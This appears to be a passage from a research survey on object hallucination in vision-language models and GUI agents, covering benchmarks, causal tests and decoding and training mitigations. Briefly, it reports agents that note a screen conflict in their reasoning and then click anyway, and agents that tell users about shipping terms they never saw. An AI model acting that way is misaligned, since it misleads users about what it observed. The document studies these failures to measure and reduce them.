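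A missed click may be only a small aiming error. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between missed clicks and their targets. ShowUI-2B, a small model that operates software, hit the target 75.9% of the time on an earlier version of ScreenSpot. More than a third of its misses landed within 0.05 of the target, where the screen is one unit wide.

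They also placed unusual icons at random on a Windows desktop background and asked two small models to find one. They sorted the answers into hits, near misses, clicks near another icon and clicks near nothing recognisable. Many errors were near misses, and few were clicks near nothing recognisable. An agent that clicks just below the order button may still describe the page correctly, whereas the agent in the checkout case hits the button but reports shipping terms it never saw.

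The target icon was always on the screen, so this experiment could not show whether the models would invent a missing one. The instructions to ShowUI-2B also required it to output only a pair of coordinates, which left it no way to indicate that an icon was missing.

### Asking for something that is not there

*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents OSWorld-G, a test with 564 items. In 54 of them, the agent should refuse because the screen doesn't contain what the instruction names. For example, the instruction may be "Click to open the Firefox browser" when there is no Firefox icon.

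Being good at locating targets on a screen evidently doesn't make a model able to detect when one is missing. Most models from early 2025 almost never refused impossible requests. UI-TARS-72B found 69.4% of the targets identifiable by their text, but refused none of the 54 impossible requests. OpenAI's Operator also refused none. Gemini-2.5-Pro was worse than UI-TARS-72B at finding text, at 59.8%, but refused 21 of the impossible requests (38.9%).

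Xie and colleagues trained their own model, Jedi-7B, with over 2.6 million examples of impossible requests, made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. It still refused only four of the 54. It may have done poorly because such mismatches are too easy. A model can learn to reject a request about a spreadsheet when the screen shows a music player, without learning to check whether a desktop full of familiar icons includes Firefox.

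Tests that score an agent's correct refusals should also count its wrong ones. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes an optional first step in which the agent checks whether an instruction is possible, and evaluates that step on both correct and wrong refusals. OSWorld-G has 510 requests that can be carried out. An agent that refused 5% of them would make about 25 wrong refusals, more than the 21 correct refusals Gemini-2.5-Pro made.

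Huang and colleagues built a larger set for newer models, with 1,174 instructions that the screen contradicts or does not support. One instruction is to click the red button when every visible button is blue. The agent succeeds if it stops and signals failure. They tested models on 874 of these instructions, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 11.5%. When prompted to check the instruction against the screen before acting, GPT-5 succeeded on 48.4% and Claude on 42.2%. With this prompt, GPT-5's success rate on ordinary instructions stayed at 76.2%, while Claude's fell from 69.7% to 67.2%.

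So the models could recognise many of these conflicts but did not normally act on them. Checking first helped less when the problem appeared only after several steps. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of 50 longer tasks of this kind, and in 12% with the extra prompt.

Some of these failures are not false reports. Huang and colleagues found that agents sometimes mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway. An agent that writes "the button is blue" and clicks it has described the screen correctly but ignored what it saw. The instruction also names the missing thing, much as a question can presuppose something that isn't there, so an agent may be deferring to the user.

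### Covering or changing the evidence

In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) altered some steps from recorded phone tasks so that the original action no longer made sense. They covered key evidence, changed the screen's content or changed the goal. The agent was then supposed to go back, stop or otherwise avoid guessing.

Qwen3-VL-8B chose the correct action in 60.4% of ordinary steps but only 13.9% of altered ones. After training that included altered steps, those figures rose to 65.6% and 80.2%. Training on ordinary steps alone left success on altered steps at 16.8%, so more practice at normal tasks did not teach the agent when to stop. When the researchers trained the model on one collection of phone tasks and tested it on another, it improved on altered steps but got worse on ordinary ones. In one direction, success on altered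 steps rose from 7.5% to 76.7%, while success on ordinary steps fell from 53.3% to 35.1%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the original failures to memorised shortcuts. An agent that taps where a covered button used to be fits that explanation, and the shortcut could be a prior about how such screens are laid out. But an agent that has learned to act at every step would fail in the same way, even if it had no expectation about the missing content. Because the test scores the agent's actions and doesn't require it to report what it sees, a failure doesn't show which explanation is correct.

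### Deleting one usual element

Very little of this work isolates co-occurrence as the cause. The experiments show that agents invent elements, accept false instructions and act without evidence. None of them compares cases where the rest of the screen makes a missing element likely with cases where it doesn't.

Screens are well suited to such a comparison. Removing an object from a photo can leave traces that cause new errors, but a tester can delete a line from a web page's code and let the browser redraw the page without a gap. The test could run as follows:

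1. Collect a few hundred real checkout pages and count which elements appear together. Choose a usual element, such as the shipping line, and an unusual one of similar size, such as a charge for gift wrapping. Keep the pages that have both.
2. Make three versions of each page: one intact, one without the shipping line and one without the gift-wrapping charge.
3. Remove any figures that would reveal the deleted amount. If the subtotal and the total are both €40, "free shipping" is a sound inference.
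4. In separate conversations, ask "Does this page show a shipping cost?" and "What is the shipping cost?", then the same two questions about gift wrapping.

The intact pages show whether the agent can read both lines when they are there. Suppose it can, and that in answering the direct question on 300 pages, it falsely reports a shipping line 54 times and a gift-wrapping charge 12 times. The false report rates are 18% and 4%, a difference of 14 percentage points with a margin of error of about five.

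This difference could still arise because shipping lines are common on shopping sites, whatever else is on the page. To test this, the tester can ask the same shipping questions about checkout pages for software downloads, which have a similar layout but nothing to deliver. If the false report rate for shipping drops from 18% to 5%, the rest of the page must be influencing the answer. That would be much better evidence of a co-occurrence prior than any earlier result, though it would not identify the training data that produced the prior.

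The same approach works for misread text. OSWorld-G's text items do not cover this well because the instruction often gives the agent the words to look for, as in "Select 'As Attachment'". A tester could instead change "Free returns" to "Fee returns" on half the pages and ask the agent to copy out the line. If small print were the only problem, the agent should misread each word as the other about equally often. If it turns "fee" into "free" far more often than the reverse, it is probably replacing what is on the screen with the more likely word.

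Finally, the tester should tell the agent to order only if shipping is free, and let it complete the purchase on the altered pages in a dummy shop. The tester can then count separately how often the agent records free shipping in its notes, places the order, and tells the user that shipping is free. An agent might make the false note on 54 pages but scroll down, find nothing and correct itself on 30 of them. Scoring only the final click would miss those corrections, and the first answer alone would overstate how often the agent misleads the user.

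## Finding out whether the prior caused the error

An assistant that reports a cup in the opening photo, where there is none, may have relied on a co-occurrence prior. At least five other things could produce the same sentence:

- **Weak perception:** the assistant mistook the rim of a bowl for a cup, or couldn't make out part of the photo.
- **A habit of saying yes:** it would have confirmed an umbrella just as readily.
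- **Pressure from the question or the answer format:** the question took a cup for granted, or the permitted answers didn't include "there isn't one".
- **A wrong label:** the photo does contain a cup, and the person who labelled it missed it.
- **Traces of editing:** the tester erased a cup from the photo but left its shadow on the tablecloth.

Several of these can act together with a prior, which does more harm when the image is unclear. An investigator therefore needs to find out how much of the error disappears without the expectation, by changing one thing about the image while keeping the model and the question the same. Researchers have tried erasing the expected object, changing the objects around it, and removing the image.

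### Erasing the object

If a tester removes the cup from a photo, there is little doubt about what is missing, so a wrong label is unlikely to explain an apparent error. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) used this method on photos from Visual Genome, a collection with labelled objects and relations. They chose pairs of objects that appear together in at least 50 images, where at least one of the two appears in 20% or more of the images containing the other. An image-editing model then erased one object from each pair, such as the wheels of a skateboard or the mustard on a hot dog.

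This part of the benchmark has 1,595 edited images with twelve questions each. The questions are of four kinds. For the hot dog without mustard, they work like this:

- A direct question asks whether there is a line of mustard on the bun.
- A common-sense question first mentions that people usually put mustard on hot dogs.
- A presupposing question asks what texture the mustard has.
- An absurd contrast asks whether the bun has mustard or a bicycle on it.

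Each kind comes in a yes-or-no, a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, answered 48.0% of the questions correctly. Qwen3VL-32B-Thinking, which Zhou and colleagues tested only with step-by-step reasoning, reached 60.7%. The Instruct version of the same model, without such reasoning, had the best score, 64.5%. Of the eleven models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, six did worse with it and five did better. The changes ranged from a loss of 8.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5VL-72B to a gain of 14.5 for LLaVA-v1.6-7B (2024), which had the lowest score without reasoning.

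Zhou and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, which would include a short answer that misdescribes the bare bun without mentioning mustard. Qwen3.5-27B's score of 48.0% therefore does not mean that it falsely reports 52% of erased objects. Accuracy also varied widely with the answer format, averaging 61.5% on yes-or-no questions, 50.4% on multiple choice and 22.1% on short answers.

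The effect of answer format is clearest in the presupposing questions. Qwen3.5-27B was wrong 92.0% of the time when it had to describe the erased object in its own words, but only 18.5% of the time when it could pick "there is no such object" from a list. Both versions presupposed the object and used the same images, so a prior about hot dogs can't explain the difference. HalluScope showed that presupposing questions are harder than direct ones, and here the form of the answer matters at least as much.

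Average accuracy was highest for common-sense questions (69.3%), followed by direct (57.8%), presupposing (55.6%) and absurd ones (31.6%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that reminding models of what is usual may make them more vigilant. But the averages by kind of question cover the same twelve questions as the averages by format, so the two sets would have the same mean if every question counted equally. The mean is 53.6% by kind and 44.7% by format, which makes the comparison between kinds of question uncertain.

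The study also lacks the controls that would isolate the effect of a prior. Zhou and colleagues used the original photos to write and check the questions, but they reported accuracies for this task only on the edited ones. Without scores on the originals, a reader can't tell whether a model would have recognised the mustard when it was there. They didn't erase unexpected objects for comparison either. In the hot-dog example, "no" is the right answer to all four yes-or-no questions, so a model that always answers "yes" would get them all wrong and one that always answers "no" would get them all right, regardless of what it had learned about hot dogs.

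Traces of editing are harder to judge. Annotators compared each edited image with the original and rejected any with visible flaws, accepting only about 40% of the images across the benchmark's three editing tasks. Subtle traces may still have remained. For example, when asked what is beneath the skateboard without wheels, one accepted answer is "A slight shadow". A model that inferred wheels from such a shadow would be using the image, even though its answer was wrong.

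### Why written reasoning doesn't settle the cause

Zhou and colleagues also tried to find the cause of each error from the model's written reasoning. They had a language model sort the wrong answers into three types. According to its labels, the tested model inferred the missing object from a visible object it is part of in 26.9% of cases, from an activity it usually goes with in 33.2%, and from the whole scene in 34.8%.

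However, they told the sorting model that any visual evidence in the reasoning was "confabulation driven by co-occurrence priors", and asked it which type of prior was responsible. The model could otherwise only label a case unclassifiable, which it did 5.1% of the time. Because the procedure assumed that priors caused the errors, the percentages can't support that claim.

The error in one published example may have had another cause. The researchers had erased an open silver laptop from a photo of an office. The model first described an office with a telephone, monitor, desk and printer, then noted that the question was about the laptop and set out to find it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the error to the office setting, and the model's reasoning does start with the office. But the laptop appears only when the model restates the question, so the error may have come from the question instead.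 Shkolnikov's warning about rationales produced after the fact applies here too.

Erasing objects from photos could provide much better evidence if testers also erased an unexpected object for comparison, like the gift-wrapping charge in the checkout test. A tester could take photos of set tables that each include a cup and an umbrella, erase one or the other, and ask about both. False reports of the erased umbrella would show the combined effect of the assistant's tendency to say yes, the wording of the question and the editing of the photo.

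If the assistant falsely reported erased cups more often than erased umbrellas, the cause could be expectation or a resemblance between cups and other tableware. Changing the tableware as well helps to tell these explanations apart.

### Changing the objects around it

Erasing a cup from an image leaves the plate and cutlery that may have led the model to report one. A tester can instead replace the plate with something that rarely appears with cups. If the prior caused the false reports of a cup, the model should then make fewer of them. This is closer to a causal test than erasing the cup because it changes the model's expectation of a cup.

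In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 757 COCO photos. They replaced one object in each photo with an unlikely one, such as a plate with a traffic cone (an invented example), and made 1,387 edited images in all. They then asked the same question about the original and the edited image, naming an absent object that often accompanies the replaced one. They also asked about an object present in both versions.

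The model and the question stay the same, so neither the wording nor a fixed tendency to answer yes can explain a change in the answers. Labelling errors should also mostly cancel out, since the absent object is the same before and after. The table shows error rates for five of the nine models, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | False reports, original → edited | False denials, original → edited |
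|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B (2025) | 24.8% → 14.6% | 9.0% → 14.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 27.6% → 20.5% | 11.1% → 13.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 9.0% → 7.5% | 20.9% → 24.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 12.6% → 12.3% | 18.1% → 26.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | 5.2% → 5.0% | 17.2% → 20.8% |

False reports became rarer in all nine models, as we would expect if a co-occurrence prior were causing them. The drop was large for Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5, but for four models it was no more than half a percentage point, which is probably too small to be meaningful. Even in Kimi-VL, more than half of the false reports remained after the swap. Other objects in the photo may have maintained the expectation, or these errors may have had another cause.

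Edited pictures might make a model more reluctant to confirm anything, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. After the edit, models said "no" more often in general, even about objects that were still there. GPT-4o's odds of saying "yes" fell by just under a fifth for both present and absent objects. A prior could also cause both changes, because the remaining object has lost one that usually appears with it.

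Xu and colleagues acknowledge that editing can leave artefacts or damage nearby objects. They discarded poor images by hand and used CLIP to check that the edited area looked more like the new object than the old one. These checks show that the swaps worked, but not that the pictures looked natural to the models. A better control would replace the plate with another object that often appears with cups, such as a bowl. If false reports of the cup fell just as much, the editing would be the cause. Ruling out resemblance would also help, since removing a fork could reduce false reports of a knife just because the fork looked like one.

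Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to such correlations. They cite Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which said that 27.3% of the unlikely objects they had inserted were absent. But it said the same of 30.0% of the ordinary objects in the original photos, so a general tendency to answer "no" explains the errors at least as well as sensitivity to the surrounding objects.

### Recognising a cow in odd company

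Gairola and colleagues reversed the test by keeping an object and measuring how well models recognise it among unusual companions. For each of COCO's 80 object types, they ranked companions by NPMI. They then compared photos of the object with companions from the top fifth of its ranking to photos of it with companions from the bottom fifth, excluding photos that had both.

They tested five families of models: object detectors with a fixed list of categories, detectors that take a text prompt, image encoders trained without labels, models like CLIP that match images to text, and multimodal language models. In all five, scores were lower for objects shown with things they don't usually appear with. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for one version of the detector Co-DINO to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The families were not all scored on the same measure, so a larger gap in one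 doesn't prove that its bias is stronger.

These comparisons rule out a general tendency to answer yes as the whole explanation, because that tendency would not depend on which other objects are in the photo. Weak perception remains possible, because the two sets contain different photos, and an object shown among objects it rarely appears with might also be smaller, darker or partly hidden.

To control the scene, Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 generated images. Each shows a main object with up to five companions, either all typical or all atypical. Some images contain only objects that never appear together in COCO's training photos. With a simple classifier on top of the image encoder DINOv3, the gap between typical and atypical images was 10.8 points when the main object was alone and only the background differed. It grew to 37.2 points with four companions,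 as expected if the companions affect the result.

Generated images of strange combinations could be harder to read, so the researchers also tested people on an earlier version of the benchmark. Participants listed what they saw in 100 images of objects alone and 100 images of objects alongside others that never appear with them in COCO. They named the main object in 98.3% of the first set and 97.3% of the second, while a fine-tuned DINOv3 model fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Poor rendering would have affected people too, so it can't explain most of the model's drop.

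The co-occurrence statistics came from the same collection as the test photos, so Gairola and colleagues also ranked the companions using a different collection, Objects365. The gaps on COCO photos shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but remained in every model they rechecked. Part of the original gap therefore depended on the statistics used to define it.

More training data did not remove the effect either. On the generated images, the gap grew from 19.3 points in the first generation of DINO to 23.9 in the third, which was trained on far more images. The generations also differ in their training methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data. Within DINOv3, the gap shrank from 28.1 points in the smallest model tested to 19.8 in the largest. Gairola and colleagues propose changing the training images directly, using a method called Anchor-Atypicality Sampling.

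These results have two limits for someone investigating an assistant. LLaVA-OneVision was the only model tested that writes text, and its gaps on the generated images were smaller and did not grow with the number of companions. The study also mainly measures whether models recognise objects that are present. Its scores fall when a model detects an absent object, but they don't separate these errors from missed objects.

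Learned co-occurrence could cause a model to miss a cow on a beach or to report a cup on an empty table, but a model can be prone to one error and not the other. In Xu and colleagues' results, changing the neighbours raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's false denials by 8.1 percentage points but lowered its false reports by only 0.3. STRANGE-Bench is good evidence that neighbours affect recognition in many vision models, but much weaker evidence that they cause an assistant to report absent objects.

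### Removing the image

One test is to leave out the image, so that there is nothing to misperceive, mislabel or edit. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) used this test on leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide", and sent them without the images.

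Every model gave mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged across the categories. When asked about the missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

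These rates depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's test with missing charts, described earlier, used different questions and scoring, and found deceptive answers in only 9% of cases for gpt-5-thinking. Asadi and colleagues also found that models noticed missing images more often in consumer apps than through developer interfaces. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that difference.

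The scoring may slightly overstate the problem. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every other answer counted as a mirage, including any general answer that didn't describe an image.

### What high scores without images mean

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding with the visual material removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept about 71% of its accuracy.

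Part of the accuracy that remains without the images is luck. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, uses yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 80% with the images, random guessing would retain 62.5% of that accuracy.

Clues in the wording of questions also explain some of the accuracy that models reach without images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It can only have used patterns in the questions and answer options. Telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the test also raised its accuracy, which suggests that its training data included similar questions, or the same ones. As with GLM-5.2's exam scores,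 high accuracy without images therefore does not show that a co-occurrence prior produced the answers.

Questions that models get wrong without the image are more useful for finding a prior. Asadi and colleagues removed every MicroVQA question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240 of 1,042. With the images restored, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on these questions. The questions have up to five options, so these scores are about as good as guessing.

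The models may have kept a wrong expectation despite the images, or these may be the hardest questions. The researchers could tell which by checking whether the models chose the same wrong option with and without the image. If the wrong answers matched much more often than chance would predict, the image probably had little influence.

The same comparison works for the missing cup. Suppose an assistant answers "yes" to "Is there a cup on the table?" in 60% of runs without a photo and 18% of runs with a photo of a table that has no cup. The photo clearly affects the answer, but not enough. If the second figure were 58%, the photo would have hardly any effect. But this comparison can't distinguish a prior from a habit of saying yes, so the tester also needs to ask about the umbrella.

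### Imagined diseases and instructions to guess

To see what kind of content models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model diagnosed disease much more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment.

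This bias towards disease fits Ahmed and colleagues' averaging account. The prompts could also have contributed, because they stated that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which people are more likely to request when something is wrong. To separate the two explanations, a tester could vary the request, for example by asking whether a routine scan looks normal, and compare the answers with how often each disease appears in collections of such images.

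Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. It was less accurate on all three tests than when it was asked the same questions without being told. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. They infer that the model relies cautiously on the text when it guesses openly, but can draw on hidden patterns it doesn't otherwise use when it behaves as if it had an image.

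This is possible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The added instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its answer, so more than one thing changed, and the test covered only one model. Asadi and colleagues say that their account of the mechanism is an inference. There is stronger support for the practical lesson that a tester who asks a model to guess may underestimate how well it can answer without the image.

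### Whether a mirage is the same failure

Asadi and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, which add unfounded details to an otherwise real situation, from mirages, which invent the situation itself. An assistant hallucinates if it sees a photo of a table and reports a cup that isn't there. It produces a mirage if it describes a table when it never received a photo. A mirage can happen to be correct if the missing photo did show what the assistant described.

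They could be treated as one failure because learned expectations may supply the content of both. In the earlier odds example, removing the image is like giving the image evidence zero weight, which leaves the probability of a cup at 60%. A model that reports a cup on a clear, empty table because it gives the photo too little weight would be partway towards answering without a photo.

But the calculation leaves out the honest answer when a photo is missing, which is that no photo arrived. Noticing that is a different task from judging whether a cup is present when there is a plate but the space beside it looks empty. A developer could prevent many mirages with software that checks for an attachment, but the check wouldn't stop an assistant from reporting an imaginary cup in a photo it did receive. An assistant could also describe missing photos and still never report an absent cup in a clear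 photo.

It therefore makes sense to test for mirages separately, though they may share a cause with false reports of expected objects. Measuring both in the same models could help show whether they do. A shared cause would be more plausible if models with high mirage rates also falsely reported expected objects more often than random objects. None of these studies made that comparison, so training that reduces mirages may leave false reports about real photos unchanged.

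### From the results to a likely cause

The table below is for testers who have asked about cups and umbrellas of similar size, in both edited and unedited photos. An error can have more than one cause, so several rows may apply to the same assistant.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| It often misses cups that are present, and makes fewer errors on larger or clearer photos | Weak perception | Whether it misses umbrellas as often |
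| It reports absent umbrellas about as often as absent cups | A habit of saying yes | Whether it also says "yes" to "Is the table free of umbrellas?" |
| It denies cups and umbrellas when asked directly, but names a colour when asked for one | Pressure from the question | Whether the error disappears when "there is none" is a listed answer |
| Two people find a cup in the photo, or can't agree | A wrong or ambiguous label | Whether the result changes without such photos |
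| It reports erased cups more often than cups missing from similar, unedited photos | Traces of editing | Whether a second editing method gives the same result |
| It reports absent cups less often when unlikely objects replace the tableware, but not when other tableware does | A co-occurrence prior | Whether it has also become more reluctant to confirm objects that are present |
| It gives the same wrong answer with and without the photo | Little influence from the image, through a prior, the wording or a habit | Whether changing the tableware or the question changes the answer |
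| It describes a cup when no photo arrived, but denies one in a clear photo without a cup | A failure to notice missing input | Whether the software's records confirm that the model received no image |

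## Weakening the prior through training and decoding

If a co-occurrence prior causes false reports, weakening it should reduce them. Researchers have tried to weaken it by changing how the model picks each word, how training teaches it to prefer some answers to others, the vectors that represent the image, and the training photos.

False reports can become rarer for two quite different reasons. The model may have become better at telling tables with cups from tables without them, or it may simply report fewer cups, including real ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from bias, has a measure for yes-or-no questions:

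d′ = z(true report rate) − z(false report rate)

The true report rate is the share of present objects that the model confirms. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the hypothetical cup test, the assistant reported 85% of the real cups and 18% of the absent ones, which gives a d′ of 1.95. If it became more cautious and reported 70% of the real cups and 7.7% of the absent ones, it would make fewer than half as many false reports, but d′ would still be 1.95. Small changes in d′ mean little because it assumes an idealised distribution of evidence.

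### Contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed a method that needs no training. At each step, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the real photo and once with a copy covered in random noise. The noisy copy should leave the model with little except its expectations, so the method marks down words that score well there:

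new score = (1 + α) × score with clean photo − α × score with noisy copy

The usual setting is α = 1. Suppose someone asks whether there is a cup on a dimly lit table that has no cup on it, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The scores below are invented.

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo | 2.1 | 2.0 | 52% |
| Noisy copy, if noise favours "yes" | 1.4 | 1.0 | 60% |
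| Result | 2.8 | 3.0 | 45% |
| Noisy copy, if noise favours "no" | 0.6 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Result | 3.6 | 2.7 | 71% |

When noise favours "yes", the method corrects the error. In the earlier odds formula, this is the same as doubling w, the weight of the image. If L is the likelihood ratio and the noisy copy carries no evidence at all, then with α = 1:

(1.5 × L^w)² / 1.5 = 1.5 × L^(2w)

The prior odds of 1.5 remain, so even in theory the method only gives the image more weight. If noise makes the model lean towards "no", the same subtraction strengthens the false report.

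Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that noise made LLaVA-1.5 lean towards "no". On POPE's random questions about COCO photos, it answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with clean photos and 28.2% with noisy ones. Contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%, but only because the model missed fewer real objects. Half the questions are about absent objects, so these figures imply that the false report rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8%.

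On the adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that would be expected in the scene, the implied false report rate rose from 9.0% to 21.2%, and d′ fell from 2.05 to 1.84. Yin and colleagues got similar accuracy gains on the random questions from sham remedies, such as adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt.

The original results looked good because Leng and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, which sometimes picks improbable words. Their method also discards any word less than a tenth as probable as the top one. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about an absent cell phone and gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. Sampling would produce a false report in 8.8% of runs, but the cut-off removes "yes", so the answer is always "no". The comparison of clean and noisy photos contributes nothing to this gain.

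Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, confirmed this on newer models. In descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 10.4% of the objects were false with sampling and 8.9% with contrastive decoding. The cut-off alone lowered the figure to 7.5%, and greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring word, lowered it to 7.3%. In LLaVA-1.5, random numbers of similar size worked better than the contrastive adjustment they replaced.

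The adjustment also pushed LLaVA-1.5 further towards "yes" on 96.5% of 257 questions that it had falsely answered "yes". A probe could still tell fairly well from the noisy run whether the object was present, so subtracting one run from the other cancelled much of the information needed for a correction. This internal analysis covered only one older model. Still, a developer who wants fewer false reports would probably do better to switch from sampling to greedy decoding than to use this adjustment.

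### Preference training

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it to favour the better one. HalluVL-DPO, which Khayatan and colleagues introduced in April 2026, applies this to questions that presuppose an absent object. (DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, the standard method that it adapts.) The researchers generated images, checked their contents with an object detector, and built pairs in several ways:

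- They gave the model a correct hint about the image to obtain a good answer and a false hint to obtain a bad one. Putting a hint on both sides keeps the two answers similar in length.
- They replaced one sentence of a description with the start of a claim about an absent object, and let the model continue from there.
- They asked another language model to change an attribute in a correct answer, as if a white napkin became a blue one.

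A language model then gave each pair a weight m. Near-identical answers got 1. A pair got 2 if, for example, both answers accepted a false assumption but one was more relevant, and 3 if one answer noticed that the object was absent and the other didn't. The loss for a pair is:

loss = −m × log σ(0.1 × (r_good − r_bad))

Here r is the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the good answer becomes twice as probable and the bad one half as probable, the loss for a pair of weight 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.63. A pair of weight 3 has three times as much influence on training.

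The training used 20,000 samples. About a third were questions about attributes of present objects, and a sixth presupposed an absent object. The table shows the weighted version's results on HalluScope's direct questions, with d′ calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Present objects confirmed | Expected absent objects reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9% → 84.3% | 41.5% → 18.7% | 1.85 → 1.90 |
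| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% → 92.0% | 14.7% → 15.2% | 2.55 → 2.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1% → 93.9% | 19.3% → 17.8% | 2.43 → 2.47 |

LLaVA-1.5 made far fewer false reports, but almost all of the change seems to come from a stronger bias towards answering "no". Khayatan and colleagues acknowledge this shift towards caution and argue that it is worthwhile where false claims do more harm than missed objects. The two Qwen models hardly changed on these questions.

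On HalluScope's presupposing questions, by contrast, the share of false assumptions that Qwen2-VL rejected rose from 58.0% to 82.8%. A model that objected to everything would also score well on this measure, but Khayatan and colleagues also used CP-Bench, a test with 750 questions about present objects and 750 about absent ones. There, Qwen2-VL's rejection of false assumptions rose from 19.2% to 75.0%, while its acceptance of true ones fell from 88.0% to 69.6%. The model became more likely to reject assumptions in general, but it also got much better at telling true ones from false ones, as the corresponding d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.19. This fits the earlier finding that models can often reject a false assumption but don't do so unprompted.

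After training, Qwen2-VL failed to accept the object's presence in about 30% of questions about objects that were in the image, up from 12%. If a user asked about the colour of a napkin in plain view, the model could answer that there is no napkin. On ordinary tasks, Qwen2-VL held steady or improved slightly, for example from 81.1% to 81.4% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 65.5% to 63.0%.

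HalluVL-DPO also cut the share of Qwen2-VL's captions that contained a false object from 37.8% to 19.4%. The main results do not pair this figure with recall, so they do not show whether the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually present. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) tested a different method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, training selected parts of LLaVA-1.5 to prefer human COCO captions to the model's own false ones and penalising object words at decoding when those parts attended little to the image. The share of false objects fell from 15.6% to 9.6%, but the captions shrank from 61 words to 30 and recall fell from 78% to 70%.

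The human captions were short, so training also taught the model to write shorter captions. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this and tested its effect by limiting all captions to 64 tokens. The share of captions with a false object still fell, from 28.0% to 21.5%. However, the trained model's captions remained much shorter within that limit, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better use of the image.

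Preference training also helps some newer models. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, a 2026 paper on another way of building preference pairs, reports that average hallucination scores fell by 12% to 25% on four models, including InternVL3.5-8B.

### Geometric debiasing

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, suspect that the trouble starts when a model converts image patches into the format it uses for words. In their account, the conversion adds patterns typical of text to the image vectors, and these drown out visual detail. The remedy has three steps:

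1. Convert a large set of captions into vectors and find their average, m.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions k₁, k₂ and so on along which the caption vectors vary most.
3. Remove the part of each image vector v that lies along the top few directions:

v_new = v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

Suppose a patch vector, measured from the average, is (6, 2, 3), and the only direction to remove is the first axis. The result is (0, 2, 3), which keeps only the two smaller components, and these may carry the visual detail. A developer can remove directions while the model is running or build the removal into training. Saini and colleagues removed two directions in their training experiments.

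On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the version without training reduced the share of false objects in captions from 10.4% to 8.2%. Recall, the share of real objects named, stayed level (67.1% before, 67.5% after), as one would expect from better grounding. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of false objects fell from 15.8% to 13.0%, but recall also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%, so some of that gain came from naming fewer objects.

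The Qwen result needs to be checked under different decoding rules. For the same model, Bendre and colleagues report figures that differ by 3.1 percentage points between sampling and greedy decoding, which is more than the 2.2-point gain here. The two studies are not directly comparable, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters.

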